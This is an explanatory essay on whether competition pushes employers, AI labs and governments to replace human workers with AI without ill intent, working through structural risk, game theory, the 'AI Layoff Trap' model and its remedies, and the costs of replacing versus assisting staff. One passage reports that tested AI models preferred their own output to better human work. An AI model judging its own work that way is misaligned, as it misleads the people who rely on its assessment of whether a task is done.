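# Do AI labs, robot makers and governments face incentives to replace human labour, even without bad actors?

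## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Most earlier machines took over one narrow kind of work, such as weaving or arithmetic. Artificial intelligence (AI) can do many kinds, because the same language model can draft a contract, answer a customer and repair a program, and robots can bring some of that ability into warehouses and factories. Employers, AI laboratories, robot makers and governments may each have good reasons, by ordinary standards, to build or adopt AI that does people's work. If they do, replacement advances even though nobody wishes anyone harm. This explanation differs from the one people tend to give for job losses, which blames someone in particular, such as an employer who cares only for profit or a laboratory that ignored the consequences.

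### Tasks, jobs and replacement

A task is a piece of work with a result, such as entering an invoice. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. An accounts clerk enters invoices, chases late payers and explains discrepancies to suppliers. A machine that can do one of these tasks may not be able to do the others.

Labour-replacing AI, with or without a robot body, does a task or a job in place of a paid person. Labour-assisting AI increases what a person can do while they stay in the work. One program can do both. Software that reads invoices replaces a clerk in that task but assists the clerk in the job by freeing time to pursue late payers. But if three clerks can now do the work of a department of five, and the firm has no additional invoices to process, two people lose their jobs to a tool that assists the other three. Whether AI replaces or assists labour therefore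 depends on the workplace as well as the software.

Economists who study automation mostly reason about tasks. They call the loss of tasks to machines "displacement" and the creation of new tasks that bring displaced workers back into paid work "reinstatement". Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) presents a framework in which new tasks always raise the demand for labour but may not arrive as fast as the old ones go. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that earlier machines left people free to move into more complex work, but they doubt this will continue because AI may compete for that work too. If it does, machines would take some of the new tasks as well.

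### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Replacing paid people with AI often saves an employer money, and it can add to a state's economic or military power.
2. Rivals punish an actor that holds back. A firm with high costs loses customers and investors to cheaper firms, and a state that automates slowly loses ground to states that automate fast.
3. Those who supply and sponsor the technology gain too. Laboratories and robot makers sell more of it, and governments hope for growth and strategic strength.
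4. Each actor's moves raise the stakes for the others. A laboratory's new system gives every employer's competitors a cheaper way to work, employers' spending pays for the next system, and one government's subsidies alarm another government.
5. So replacement can advance without any actor who wants workers to suffer.

Some employers may well enjoy getting rid of their staff or their union, but if the premises hold, replacement would go on without those employers.

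The word "often" in the first step matters because nobody has a reason to replace workers with AI that costs more than it saves. Kulveit and colleagues give general reasons to expect savings. A person's expertise takes years to build and can't be copied, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Human labour is also subject to minimum wages, safety rules and social contributions, which have few equivalents for machines. Their own argument, set out in six claims, is similar to this one but goes much further, ending with humanity unable to influence the economy, culture or the state. The argument about jobs can be sound even if that larger one is not.

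The claim does not depend on superhuman AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes a "replacement doctrine" in which AI takes over some or most human tasks, faster and more cheaply, while the economy and the balance of power between states stay broadly the same. That is enough to give employers a motive to replace workers. Governments may have a stronger motive if they accept what the survey calls the "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower all the others. Even a government that is unsure of this may have reason to hurry if it suspects that a rival government believes it.

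### Structural risk

People who study the dangers of AI long sorted them into misuse, in which someone uses AI for a bad purpose, and accidents, in which an AI system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in the chain of causes, the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. Structural risk is danger that arises from the situation actors are in, without malice or any single accident.

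Cars illustrate the difference between misuse, accidents and structural harm. A thief who drives through a shop window misuses a car, and a car whose brakes fail causes an accident. Stopping the thief or mending the brakes would prevent the harm. A rush-hour jam is structural, because it forms even though every car works as designed and every driver has a good reason to be on the road. If one commuter stayed at home, the jam would be about as long as before. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the same test, by which a risk is structural if its level stays roughly the same after one agent changes course.

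They distinguish two directions of influence, and the argument about jobs uses both. AI can change the situation people are in. For example, it could displace labour if it makes substituting capital for workers more and more attractive. The situation can also change what people do with AI, as in their example of the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

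*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, so a crash can be both an accident and a structural failure. It warns that asking what share of AI risk is "structural" therefore makes little sense. The same applies to lost jobs. Two firms may install the same AI software, one to break a strike and the other to survive a price war, and competitive pressure may have driven both. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate "competitive dynamics" and "inequality and unemployment" as separate risks, whereas the argument here treats competition as a cause of unemployment.

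The word "structural" may let people off too lightly. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked, in the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, that it suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Yet the Uber engineers decided to switch off a brake. A commenter on the *Clarifications* post pointed to the finer scale that lawyers use, which runs from intent through "oblique intent" (a side effect the actor knew about), recklessness and negligence to pure accident. An employer who automates a call centre knows that the staff will lose their wages, and so ranks quite high on that scale without wanting the result. "No bad actors" should therefore mean only that nobody aims at the harm, since people may still foresee it and be responsible for it.

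### The prisoner's dilemma

Sensible people can keep doing something that leaves them all worse off, partly because of externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on others, and so the chooser ignores it. The standard example is a pasture open to every herdsman in a village. Each extra cow brings its owner income, while all the herdsmen share the damage to the grass, so each owner keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined.

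Game theory is the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, and the prisoner's dilemma is a simple game with two players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a prosecutor who holds two robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and fare worse than if they had stayed silent.

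Two rival firms can face a choice like the robbers'. Each can replace its staff with AI or hold back. The numbers below are invented and only rank each firm's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Firm A's number first.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B replaces staff |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A replaces staff | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by replacing its staff. If B replaces its staff, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by replacing its own. Replacing staff is therefore A's dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do, and the same is true for B. Both replace their staff and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

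This requires neither ill will nor suspicion, because each firm can decide from its own payoffs alone. Both firms can also end up in the trap when only one has a dominant strategy. Suppose A would replace its staff whatever B did, while B would hold back as long as A did. B knows A's position, so it replaces its staff too, to avoid its worst outcome.

The table cannot show whether real employers face numbers like these. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives a version with many firms from a demand externality, meaning that when one firm's laid-off workers spend less, other firms lose sales. In the model, the trap disappears for a firm without competitors or when displaced workers recover all their lost income.

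### Why talking is not enough

Some group failures look like this one but are much easier to fix. In the stag hunt, a game that goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters who work together catch a stag, for a payoff of 4 each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Unlike the prisoners, each hunter wants to cooperate if the other does, but may doubt that the other will. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either animal can expect 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so takes the hare.

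This is a coordination problem, and talk can solve it. A hunter who has settled on hare gains nothing by luring the partner to the stag, so "I'll come for the stag" is worth believing. Economists call such messages cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't change anyone's payoff or bind anyone. *Communication in coordination games*, a paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, reports experiments in which pairs of players could send such messages before they chose. In games where one option was safer, two-way messages always led the players to the better outcome, but one-way messages did not. In a second kind of game, one-way messages helped, while two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures.

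In a prisoner's dilemma, firm B learns nothing from the same words, because firm A wants B to hold back whatever A itself plans to do and would promise restraint either way. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a job applicant. If she would be miserable in a job beyond her ability, the employer can believe what she reports about herself, but if she wants the better-paid job regardless, her claim to high ability carries no information.

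So it matters which game employers or governments are playing. If a firm would rather keep its staff provided its competitors do too, assurances might be enough. If it would rather be the only one to cut, its competitors need something that changes the payoffs, such as a tax, a law or a contract with penalties. Repeated play can also help. The prisoners choose only once, but firms and states deal with each other many times, so a player can respond to an earlier betrayal. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the prisoner's dilemma, had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the pair did not betray each other in every round. John Nash pointed out that when such a game has no fixed end, a player can rationally cooperate until the other defects and then never cooperate again, and that this threat can sustain cooperation. This requires each side to see what the other has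 done.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The argument supports two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The weak claim is that labour-replacing AI benefits employers, laboratories, robot makers and governments often enough that replacement advances even without ill will. The strong claim is that nobody can resist these incentives, so restraint always breaks down. Restraint here means holding back from building or adopting labour-replacing AI that would benefit the actor in the short run.

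The weak claim does not depend on a prisoner's dilemma. If both firms in the table gained by cutting staff, they would still cut staff, and the workers would bear the whole loss. The strong claim does depend on the dilemma, and it also implies that no tax, treaty, contract or threat of retaliation can change the payoffs for long. Evidence of incentives to replace workers, however plentiful, does not show that these measures would fail.

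Ordinary business results could undermine the weak claim. The incentive to replace people would be weak or absent if firms that did so performed no better over several years than similar firms that kept their workers, after counting the cost of integrating the AI, checking its work and fixing its mistakes. The same would be true if AI labs earned more from tools that assist people than from systems that replace them, and countries that were slow to automate were no worse off. A single failed chatbot would not undermine the claim, because the claim is about a tendency. A single announcement of layoffs "because of AI" would not confirm it either, since firms also cut staff for other reasons and may prefer to blame the technology.

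The strong claim is easier to refute, because it would take only one clear case of lasting restraint among rivals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention two agreements that show competing states can agree to restrain themselves: the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. But neither covered a technology that promises savings on wages in nearly every industry, and the missile treaty ended when the United States withdrew in 2002, thirty years after signing it.

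*The future of AI is already written*, an essay by Mechanize, a company that works toward automating the whole economy, maintains that attempts to steer technology only delay the inevitable. Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects this determinism. Stated this way, the strong claim is compatible with a pause of any length, so it needs a time limit before anyone can test it. Delay also matters to the people it affects. A treaty that delayed automation for thirty years would do nearly as much for a clerk of thirty-five as a permanent ban, because thirty years is most of a working life.

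## Why competing employers cut more jobs than they would choose together

Rival firms fall into a prisoner's dilemma only if their profits follow a particular pattern. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive that pattern from the demand externality. A firm that replaces an employee with AI keeps all the savings on wages but bears only a small part of the lost sales, because all the firms in the market share them. This result is theoretical. The paper contains no estimate of the effect's size in any real economy, and the numbers below are illustrations.

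### How each firm decides

The model has one sector with N identical firms. Each firm has the same number of tasks, all initially done by workers at a wage of w per task. AI can do a task at a lower cost c, so a firm saves s = w − c on every task it automates. Some tasks are harder to automate than others because the firm has to rebuild more of its routines around the software. A firm that automates a share x of its tasks therefore pays an integration cost of kx²/2 for every task it started with, where k measures how hard integration is. Under this formula, each further task costs more to integrate than the one before.

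Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's products. A replaced worker recovers a share η of the lost wage, through a new job or through benefits, and loses the rest. Each replacement therefore takes this much out of the sector's sales:

l = λ(1 − η)w

The firms make equal quantities and sell at one price, so they split the sector's revenue equally. When any firm replaces a worker, every firm loses l/N in sales, including the firm that did the replacing. Per task, a firm's profit changes by

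sx − (l/N)(x + the sum of the other firms' shares) − kx²/2.

A firm that automates slightly more gains s, loses l/N in sales and pays kx for the extra integration. It should continue until the gain no longer exceeds the two costs, which happens at

x = (s − l/N)/k,

or at 0% or 100% if the formula gives a value outside that range.

The other firms' choices do not appear in this formula. Their layoffs lower the firm's profit, but by the same amount however much it automates, so they do not affect its best choice. Each firm therefore has a dominant strategy, and firms that fully foresee the loss of customers still automate.

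If the firms could pick one share for everybody, they would have to count the whole loss l, because between them they bear all of it. The share that gives them the highest joint profit is

x = (s − l)/k.

Over-automation is the gap between the two shares, l(1 − 1/N)/k.

### Seven firms

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, so a firm saves 0.7 for each worker it replaces. Workers spend half their income in the sector (λ = 0.5), replaced workers recover 30% of their wage (η = 0.3), and k is 1. Each replacement then reduces the sector's sales by 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) × 1 = 0.35. With seven firms, a single firm loses 0.35 / 7 = 0.05 in sales.

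Each firm therefore automates 0.7 − 0.05 = 65% of its tasks. Together they would have chosen 0.7 − 0.35 = 35%. At 35%, each firm's profit rises by about 0.061 per task, or 6% of its original wage bill. At 65%, it rises by only about 0.016. Workers' income falls to 75.5% of its starting level under the joint choice and to 54.5% under competition. Competition leaves both owners and workers worse off than the joint choice would, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the result as waste, not as a transfer from one group to the other.

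The firms still end up slightly better off than if AI had never arrived, because competition removes only about three quarters of the possible gain. Even if the seven firms coordinated perfectly, they would hand 35% of their tasks to AI, because doing so raises their profits. That is more than half of the replacement in this example, and the demand externality accounts for the other 30 percentage points.

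The joint choice is also a harsh standard for workers, because it is based only on profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use it because it is the case in which intervention is hardest to justify. They also consider a planner who gives some weight to workers' income. In this example, the planner's preferred share of automation falls quickly as that weight rises. With a weight of one third on workers' income and two thirds on profits, the planner would allow no automation.

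### The pure dilemma

Without integration costs (k = 0), all tasks are equally easy to automate, so a firm automates either all of them or none. With ten firms, a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.8, λ = 0.8 and η = 0.2, automating a task saves a firm 0.2 and removes 0.64 from the sector's sales, of which that firm bears 0.064. The table shows one firm's change in profit per task.

| | The other nine hold back | The other nine replace everyone |
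|---|---|---|
| The firm holds back | 0 | −0.576 |
| The firm replaces everyone | +0.136 | −0.44 |

Each of the ten firms is 0.136 better off if it replaces its staff, whatever the other nine do. So all ten replace their staff, and each loses 0.44. A firm that kept its staff while the others replaced theirs would lose the most, because their layoffs would reduce its sales and it would save nothing on wages.

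The dilemma arises in this version only if the saving is large enough for a single firm to gain by replacing its workers, but too small to make up for the sales that all the firms lose together. If the AI cost fell below 0.36, the saving would exceed 0.64 and all ten firms would earn more by replacing everyone. The dilemma would disappear, but the former workers would still be living on a fifth of their old income. Low integration costs can also remove the dilemma. If k were 0.3 in the seven-firm example, the firms would replace all their workers whether they competed or cooperated.

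The over-automation gap can be zero when the outcome for workers is at its worst. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against reading a zero gap as good news. They argue that once replacing everyone maximises the firms' joint profits, the firms are no longer making a mistake from their own point of view, so the remaining problem is how to distribute income.

### More rivals and better AI

A monopolist avoids the trap because it bears all of l. In the seven-firm example, a single firm would automate 35%, the same share the seven firms would choose together. Two firms would automate 52.5% each. A hundred firms would automate almost 70%, and nearly all of the profit gain would be gone. Competition gives each firm less reason to care about the customer spending its job cuts remove, although economists usually expect competition to make firms serve the public better.

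The pure dilemma also starts only if there are enough firms. In the ten-firm example, the threshold is l/s = 3.2 firms. With three firms, each would lose about 0.21 in sales for every worker it replaced, more than the 0.2 it would save, so none would automate. With a fourth firm, all of them would replace every worker. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that this threat can deter a newcomer if it foresees that its arrival would set off the race and ruin its own profits. Otherwise, free entry does not solve the problem, because with more firms each bears a smaller share of the loss.

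Cheaper AI raises the share of tasks that competing firms automate and the share they would choose together by the same amount, so the gap between the two stays the same until the firms reach full automation. AI that also produces more than a worker does widens the gap, because a firm that automates ahead of its rivals can then take some of their customers. Suppose AI produced 10% more per task in the seven-firm example, and buyers other than the sector's own workers spent ten times one firm's wage bill on the sector's products. Each firm would then automate about 78% of its tasks, and its profit would be about 0.03 lower than before AI arrived. The joint choice would remain 35%, because the firms cannot take customers from one another if all seven expand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who runs to stay in the same place. They concede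 that their measure understates what consumers gain, because lower prices let each dollar buy more.

Falling wages could stop the race to automate. If replaced workers bid wages down to the cost of AI, firms would save nothing by automating. But everyone still in work would then earn about what a machine costs, and minimum wages would probably keep wages from falling that far.

The political writer John Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, calls the model "Marx's concept of coercive competition put in the language of conventional economics". Marx thought that competition forces firms into choices that are rational for each of them but undermine the conditions they all need. The model's algebra adds the conditions under which this happens.

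### Six remedies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies against their model. Applied to the seven-firm example, their formulas give these results:

| Remedy | Firms automate | Joint choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises η from 0.3 to 0.6 | 67% | 50% |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Profit tax | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| Six of the seven firms act as one | 40% (the seventh: 65%) | 35% |
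| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

Retraining helps replaced workers recover more of their income, so each layoff reduces sales by less. Firms then automate slightly more, but the gap between how much they automate and how much they would choose together narrows because automation does less harm. Wage insurance and severance pay work similarly because they also replace lost wages.

A universal basic income goes to everyone, employed or not. It raises the sector's sales by a fixed amount, however many workers a firm replaces, so it doesn't change the firm's best choice. The payment does raise living standards, but it may also widen the gap by raising profits and drawing new firms into the market. This conclusion applies only to an unconditional payment financed from general revenue. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, accepts the automation tax but disputes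 the paper's conclusion about basic income. Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, would also let firms avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for instance through a four-day week at full pay or a payment to displaced workers.

A profit tax takes the same fraction of profit at every level of automation, so it doesn't change which level is most profitable. It becomes useful only when firms would replace everyone even if they cooperated. In that case, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue, the right policy is a profit tax that pays for a basic income, because the task is to return income to households.

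Sharing profits with workers returns only a little money to the sector. Even if workers received all of the profits, the seven firms would still automate about 61% of their tasks. No owner would share profits voluntarily, because each dollar a firm gives away raises its own sales by only about 7 cents. Workers spend half of the dollar in the sector, and the firm gets a seventh of that.

Bargaining fails whether a firm negotiates with its workers or with its rivals. If workers negotiate severance pay, the cost discourages some layoffs, but most of the lost sales fall on rival firms, which take no part in the negotiation. If the firms bargain with one another, each would rather stay outside the agreement. When six firms act as one, the seventh gains 0.091 per task by staying out, against 0.061 if it joined. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that rivals cannot easily see how far a firm has automated,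 and that automation is hard to undo once a firm has broken the agreement.

The remaining option, a per-task tax, follows the economist Arthur Pigou's proposal that people who impose a cost on others should pay a charge equal to that cost. Here the charge is the part of l that falls on rivals, l(1 − 1/N), or 0.30 in the example. Each firm then faces the full cost of a layoff and chooses 35%. Unlike rivals, a tax office can demand payroll and purchasing records. It could also spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later. But if the state keeps the money, each firm's profit is about 0.044 below its level before AI, which is worse for the firm than the trap. Firms would have reason to support the tax only if they got the revenue back. A tax in one country could also push automation abroad.

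### How much depends on the assumptions

The share of wages that workers spend in the sector that employs them, λ, largely determines how many more tasks competing firms automate than they would choose together. A value of 0.5 is very high for any single industry, since few people spend half their pay on what their own industry sells. If λ were 0.02, the seven firms would automate 69.8% of their tasks, only slightly more than the 68.6% they would choose together. A value of 0.5 makes sense only if the "sector" stands for a large part of the consumer economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a one-sector model understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in every other. That is a fair point, but it makes the argument depend on total spending in the economy, and macroeconomists have well-developed reasons to doubt such arguments.

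The money a firm saves on wages goes to its owners, and the basic model assumes that they spend none of it in the sector. *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, a critique of the paper, lists this among the assumptions behind the result, together with the single closed sector, the identical firms and the fixed cost of AI. Even if owners spent half their profits in the sector, the seven firms would still automate about 61% of their tasks. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of local economies, in which spending by owners changes the strength of the effect without removing it. Fast re-employment can remove it, but only if the workers find their new jobs locally, because wages earned elsewhere do not return to the firms that lost the sales.

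Physical output does not fall in the basic model. Every firm still makes and sells the same quantity, but weaker demand lowers the price. Some of what the owners lose therefore goes to buyers whose incomes have not changed. Whether the whole economy loses anything depends on what happens to the money no longer spent in the sector.

The usual answer is that someone else will spend the income workers lose. An AI crash scenario that Citrini Research published in February 2026 drew several replies like this. The financial site Finviz quoted one from a commentator named MacDonell, who invoked Say's law, the principle that production generates income for someone who will probably spend it. In an appendix to the June 2026 version of their paper, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas respond that rich owners put extra income into luxuries and savings, and that firms selling cheap goods to millions of people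 cannot quickly switch to selling luxuries.

If owners save more, interest rates should fall until someone else borrows the money and spends or invests it, and total demand recovers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that when interest rates can adjust freely, the lost demand moves elsewhere and the automation tax has no justification. They think the loss is real if interest rates are already near zero, so the central bank cannot cut them enough, or if displaced workers cannot borrow against their future earnings, so lower rates do not help them. Their model has one period and no interest rate, so they do not derive this argument from it.

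This concession greatly narrows the paper's main policy conclusion, and economists disagree about how often the conditions hold. A month before the paper appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argued that the central bank would keep its influence and that a liquidity trap, in which low interest rates no longer stimulate spending, would require a miserable environment for investment. MacDonell also judged the United States to be far from such a trap. By contrast, The Jackpot's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* describes a "paradox of productivity" much like the paper's trap, in which automation is profitable for each firm but lowers sales and profits for all of them. The paradox arises only if demand falls enough.

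In *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (2026), Bank of Canada economists Brault, Haghighi and Yang model an economy in which AI spreads through one sector and wages do not fall easily. This causes unemployment unless the central bank loosens its policy. But the central bank can only influence total spending, so it cannot direct help to the sector that is losing jobs. Lower interest rates may therefore restore overall demand and still leave that sector's former workers without jobs.

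### When replaced workers do better

The result reverses if replaced workers earn more than before. With η = 1.3, each replacement adds to the sector's sales, but the firm that makes it receives only a seventh of the benefit. The seven firms then automate 72% of their tasks when 85% would be best for them jointly, and the correct policy is a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this case is unlikely in the near term, citing a 1993 study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan that found large and lasting earnings losses among displaced workers.

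The value of η probably depends on how long one waits. *finally we have created the silver bullet*, a sceptical economics newsletter post, points out that if 30% of the workforce wanted jobs and could not find them, somebody could get rich by hiring them. It also accepts that unemployment can last long enough to do harm before that happens. The trap requires only that period of unemployment, but if the period is short, the trap is small and temporary.

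Replacing workers can also create jobs in the same industry, but the model excludes this possibility by fixing each firm's output. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, explains that when automation makes a product cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the industry needs more workers than before. In such an industry, a firm that automates does not necessarily take customers from its rivals.

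### Other models of excessive automation

Firms may also automate too much for reasons other than competition. Beraja and Zorzi (2025) study displaced workers who cannot borrow while they look for new jobs, a hardship that firms ignore when they decide how fast to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that this problem would exist even with a single firm and that its remedy protects workers, whereas their layoff trap requires competition and harms owners too. If Beraja and Zorzi are right, a monopolist would escape the layoff trap but still cut jobs too quickly.

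In *The Reverse Big Push*, automation can become self-fulfilling because firms automate when they expect others to. That resembles a coordination problem more than a prisoner's dilemma, so assurances between employers might help. They could not in the basic model of *The AI Layoff Trap*, where a firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. This changes when AI produces more than the workers it replaces, because the customers a firm can win then depend on how much its rivals produce.

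*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* uses US data to calibrate a rival model in which workers and employers take time to find each other. In one of its three possible outcomes, productivity more than triples and employment falls by 23% in the long run, with half of the loss in the first five years. In another, AI drives sustained growth and has little effect on employment. These figures measure job losses, not over-automation, and the outcomes differ too widely for the calibration to settle much.

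No comparable figure exists for the layoff trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, which would be hard to explain without the demand externality because cheaper technology normally raises profits. They acknowledge that this would take more displacement than the layoffs so far have caused, and they describe their contribution as "identifying a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis". They proved that competing firms automate too much if their customers lose income and nothing else makes up for it, but The London Economic presented this as a forecast in *Economists publish mathematical proof that AI will destroy the economy*.

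## When it pays to replace workers and when it pays to assist them

In the model behind the layoff trap, an employer needs to know only the price of AI per task and how difficult it is to integrate. A real employer also has to pay people to check the AI's work and correct its mistakes. These expenses can make replacing workers cost more than it saves, even when the AI itself is nearly free.

### One employer's sums

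Suppose a firm pays ten clerks $60,000 each to process 100,000 invoices a year. It could buy AI that processes an invoice for $0.50 and keep two clerks to check the doubtful ones. The ten clerks let mistakes through on 0.2% of invoices, while the AI and two clerks would let them through on 1%. Each mistake costs $100 to fix. Switching to AI would also require $300,000 of new software and procedures, a cost the firm would spread over three years. These numbers are invented.

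| Yearly cost | Ten clerks | AI and two clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| AI | $0 | $50,000 |
| Mistakes | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Reorganising | $0 | $100,000 |
| Total | $620,000 | $370,000 |

Replacing the workers saves $250,000 a year. This saving depends far more on the error rate than on the price of the AI. Free AI would save only another $50,000, but the saving would disappear if 3.5% of invoices went wrong instead of 1%.

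A firm can't yet count on AI to do the checking either. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them poor judges of whether a job is finished. Research is harder to check than invoices, so the result is weaker evidence about routine clerical work.

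The firm could instead keep all ten clerks and give them the AI. If the software costs $50,000 and training costs $30,000, assisting the clerks is more profitable than replacing them only when they use the time saved to bring in more than $330,000 a year, perhaps by chasing late payers. A firm may manage that easily if it has a backlog of useful work, but not if its clerks would have nothing else to do.

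### Why employers may lean toward replacement

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that technologists, executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to build machines that imitate people and too little to extend what people can do. This is partly because an executive who wants to automate a task already has a description of it and a budget for it, whereas assisting people well often means inventing a new way of working. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power, and with it the ability to change the situation. He also thinks imitation gives up most of the possible gain. If someone had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had leisure and plenty of pottery, but none of the things people have invented since.

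Replacing workers can be profitable even when it barely raises productivity. In the example, if 3.4% of invoices went wrong, the firm would save only $10,000 a year by cutting eight jobs that together paid $480,000. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technology "so-so" because it is good enough for a firm to adopt but barely better than the workers it displaces. Excellent automation makes goods much cheaper, which raises demand for labour elsewhere, but so-so automation displaces the same people without that offsetting demand.

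Some replacement wastes resources. Suppose the clerks, who earn $60,000, could earn only $45,000 elsewhere, because a union bargained well or the firm pays extra to keep its staff. At an error rate of 3%, the firm spends an additional $430,000 on AI, mistakes and reorganising to save $480,000 in wages, so it gains $50,000. But the eight clerks' labour is worth only $360,000 to other employers, so the economy loses $70,000. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms target jobs like these, which pay above the market rate, for automation. They estimate that in the United States between 1980 and 2016 this kind of waste offset 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation. Their estimate covers older machines and software, but an employer deciding about AI has the same reason to start with staff paid above the market rate.

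In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect replacement to begin with the cheapest staff. They imagine an AI system that does any task 20% faster and 10% better than a junior employee, for $10,000 a year. They think most firms would stop recruiting rather than ignore the system or fire everybody. Large firms lose people to promotion, retirement and other employers every year, so a hiring freeze would shrink the bottom layer without redundancies. Later systems would replace workers in the next layer up, and managers could use a recession or a bad quarter to make layoffs. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement". Its last stage, which they label speculative, is firms with no human staff. They say several things could slow the process, including regulation, unions, sceptical investors and a lack of competition.

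The freeze on junior hiring reduces the future supply of experienced staff, though the firm itself may not be affected. Juniors learn the business by doing its simplest tasks, and some of them become its managers. A firm that stops training them can hope to recruit experienced people its rivals have trained, but that only works while the rivals keep hiring juniors.

*AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* (Gans, 2022) shows that competitors need not crush a firm that holds back from adopting AI, contrary to what Drago and Laine assume. Gans models AI as a tool for predicting demand, which lets a firm hire more labour when prices will be high and less when they will be low. As more firms adopt it, prices vary less, so the prediction becomes less valuable to the next firm. Under some conditions, adopters even raise the profits of firms that stay out. But this result is about forecasting, and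 Gans accepts that competition does spur adoption of ordinary cost-cutting technology, which AI agents that carry out the work resemble much more closely.

### Why assistance may pay better

The invoice example treats tasks as separate, so the firm can automate one without affecting the others. In many jobs, though, the tasks depend on each other. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas points out that a cook who follows only most of a recipe has not made dinner. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed a space shuttle in 1986. The qualities of the tasks multiply to give the quality of the product, so one bad task spoils the whole.

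*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest. Suppose a job has three tasks, the worker has six hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Spending two hours on each gives an output of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a machine does one task at a quality of only 1.5, the worker can spend three hours on each of the others, and output rises to 1.5 × 3 × 3 = 13.5. The firm gains even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did.

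Now let the machine take two tasks, with the worker spending all six hours on the last, and compare that with a machine doing all three:

| Quality of the machine | Output with the worker | Output without | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| 5 | 150 | 125 | 25 |
| 6 | 216 | 216 | 0 |

At first the worker becomes more valuable as the machine improves, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation. They add that indices which average exposure across a job's tasks will overstate displacement. In the table, the worker's contribution doubles between the first row and the second, then falls to nothing once the machine matches a person who gives the last task full attention. In such a job, pay could rise for years until shortly before the job disappears.

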